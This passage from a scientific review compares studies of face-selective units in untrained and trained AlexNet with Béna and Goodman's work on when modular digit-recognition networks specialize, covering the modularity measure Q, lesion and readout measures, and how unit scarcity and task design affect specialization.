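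That last finding conflicts with Baek and colleagues, who reported that their untrained units also preferred faces in four sets of pictures not used to find the units. The new sets in their 2021 experiment consisted of faces, while Prince and colleagues changed the images of every category, including the objects compared with faces. A random unit that responds to some accidental property of one set of objects could therefore pass Baek's test and fail Prince's. The two groups also examined different layers and used different rules to select units, so the disagreement may have more than one source.

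The studies also disagree about the effect of training. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three versions of ImageNet and measured the remaining face units. The table gives the number of units they analyzed.

| Training images | Face-selective units | Strength of preference, compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 4,267 | |
| 500 categories without recognisable faces | 2,452 | Weaker |
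| The original ImageNet | 3,561 | Weaker |
| ImageNet with face images added | 3,585 | Stronger |

Baek and colleagues found that only training with added face images sharpened the units' preference for faces, and even then the number of face-selective units fell. They suggest that training prunes weakly tuned units and sharpens the rest. Prince and colleagues found that training on the original ImageNet was enough to make the units both more numerous and more selective. ImageNet contains faces but doesn't label them, so the disagreement affects whether we should expect a network to need a separate task for a distinctive kind of image before it develops reliable units for it.

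Removing faces from the training images weakened the face units, as expected if the training images make units specialize. That explanation would be wrong for faces if a network trained without any faces had face units as numerous and reliable as those of a network trained on the usual images. Khosla and Wehbe came close to finding this, but their networks learned from the brain activity of people who had seen faces.

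A network with random weights has no abilities to lose, so it cannot show a dissociation until someone trains at least a readout. Its random weights may still make some units slightly better for faces than others, and training may then make the network depend on those units. To test this, researchers could identify those units before training, then check after training whether lesioning them harms face recognition more than lesioning other units.

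### Too few units or connections

Béna and Goodman examined scarcity in their digit networks, whose two built-in modules hardly specialized even with only a tenth of the possible connections between them. Each module received one digit, and the network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit was odd or even.

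Network scientists measure how modular a network's wiring is with a number called *Q*. For two modules of equal size, with a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them, it is

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

*Q* is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when there are no connections between them. With a tenth of those connections, *Q* is 0.41, so wiring that is highly modular by this measure did not guarantee specialized modules.

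The researchers measured specialization in three ways. First, they trained a small classifier to name each digit from one module's activity, which shows what information the module holds. Second, they trained a readout on the activity of both modules, then silenced one module and measured how much worse the readout became at naming each digit. Third, they changed one digit while keeping the other the same and measured how similar a module's activity stayed. They rescaled each score so that 0 means chance performance or no link, and 1 means perfect performance or a perfect link. For example, if guessing is right 10% of the time and a classifier names a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5. The module's specialization is the difference, 0.4.

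All three measures rose and fell together, agreeing better than selectivity and importance do in larger networks. Béna and Goodman had an easier problem, because they knew where each module began and ended. The lesion measure also used a newly trained readout, so it shows which digit's information was lost, but not directly how the network's own answers would change.

They then varied the network and the task.

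| Change | Effect on specialization |
|---|---|
| Fewer connections between modules | Stronger, mainly when each module receives only its own digit |
| Fewer units in each module | Stronger, mainly when both modules receive both digits |
| The two digits are often the same | Weaker |
| Letters from two separate sets replace the digits | Stronger |
| A layer of five units sits between the modules and the output | Stronger |
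| Each module has its own output, and the more confident one decides | Weaker |

When both modules received both digits, they specialized once a single module was too small to recognise both digits on its own. With more units, each module could recognise both, and nothing in training discouraged the duplication. Changing the digits showed that a shortage of units was not the only influence. Modules divided the work less when one digit could be inferred from the other, and more when the two inputs were different in kind. Such a difference would make knowledge of one input less useful for the other, which is close to the conflict explanation.

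Specialization also changed within a single trial. With many connections between modules, it collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. When the inputs were noisy, it kept falling because the modules continually received new information to exchange. When only one digit had appeared, the module whose digit had not yet appeared began to represent the other one. Lesioning the same module early or late in a trial could therefore lead to different conclusions about its function.

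Driscoll and colleagues suspected that small networks reuse computations because they lack the resources for separate copies, so they trained networks nearly ten times as large and removed the noise. The large networks still used shared computations for related tasks. Similarly, ample resources did not lead Béna and Goodman's modules to divide the digits.

Networks may not need a shortage of units to specialize. Miao and Dobs successfully retrained the face and object network with many of its filters switched off, which suggests it had capacity to spare, yet the original network had divided its filters sharply. Units may still have been scarce earlier in training, before the network had found efficient features. Training the same design with narrower and wider layers would distinguish these possibilities. If scarcity causes the division, the segregation between faces and objects should weaken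 as the layers widen.
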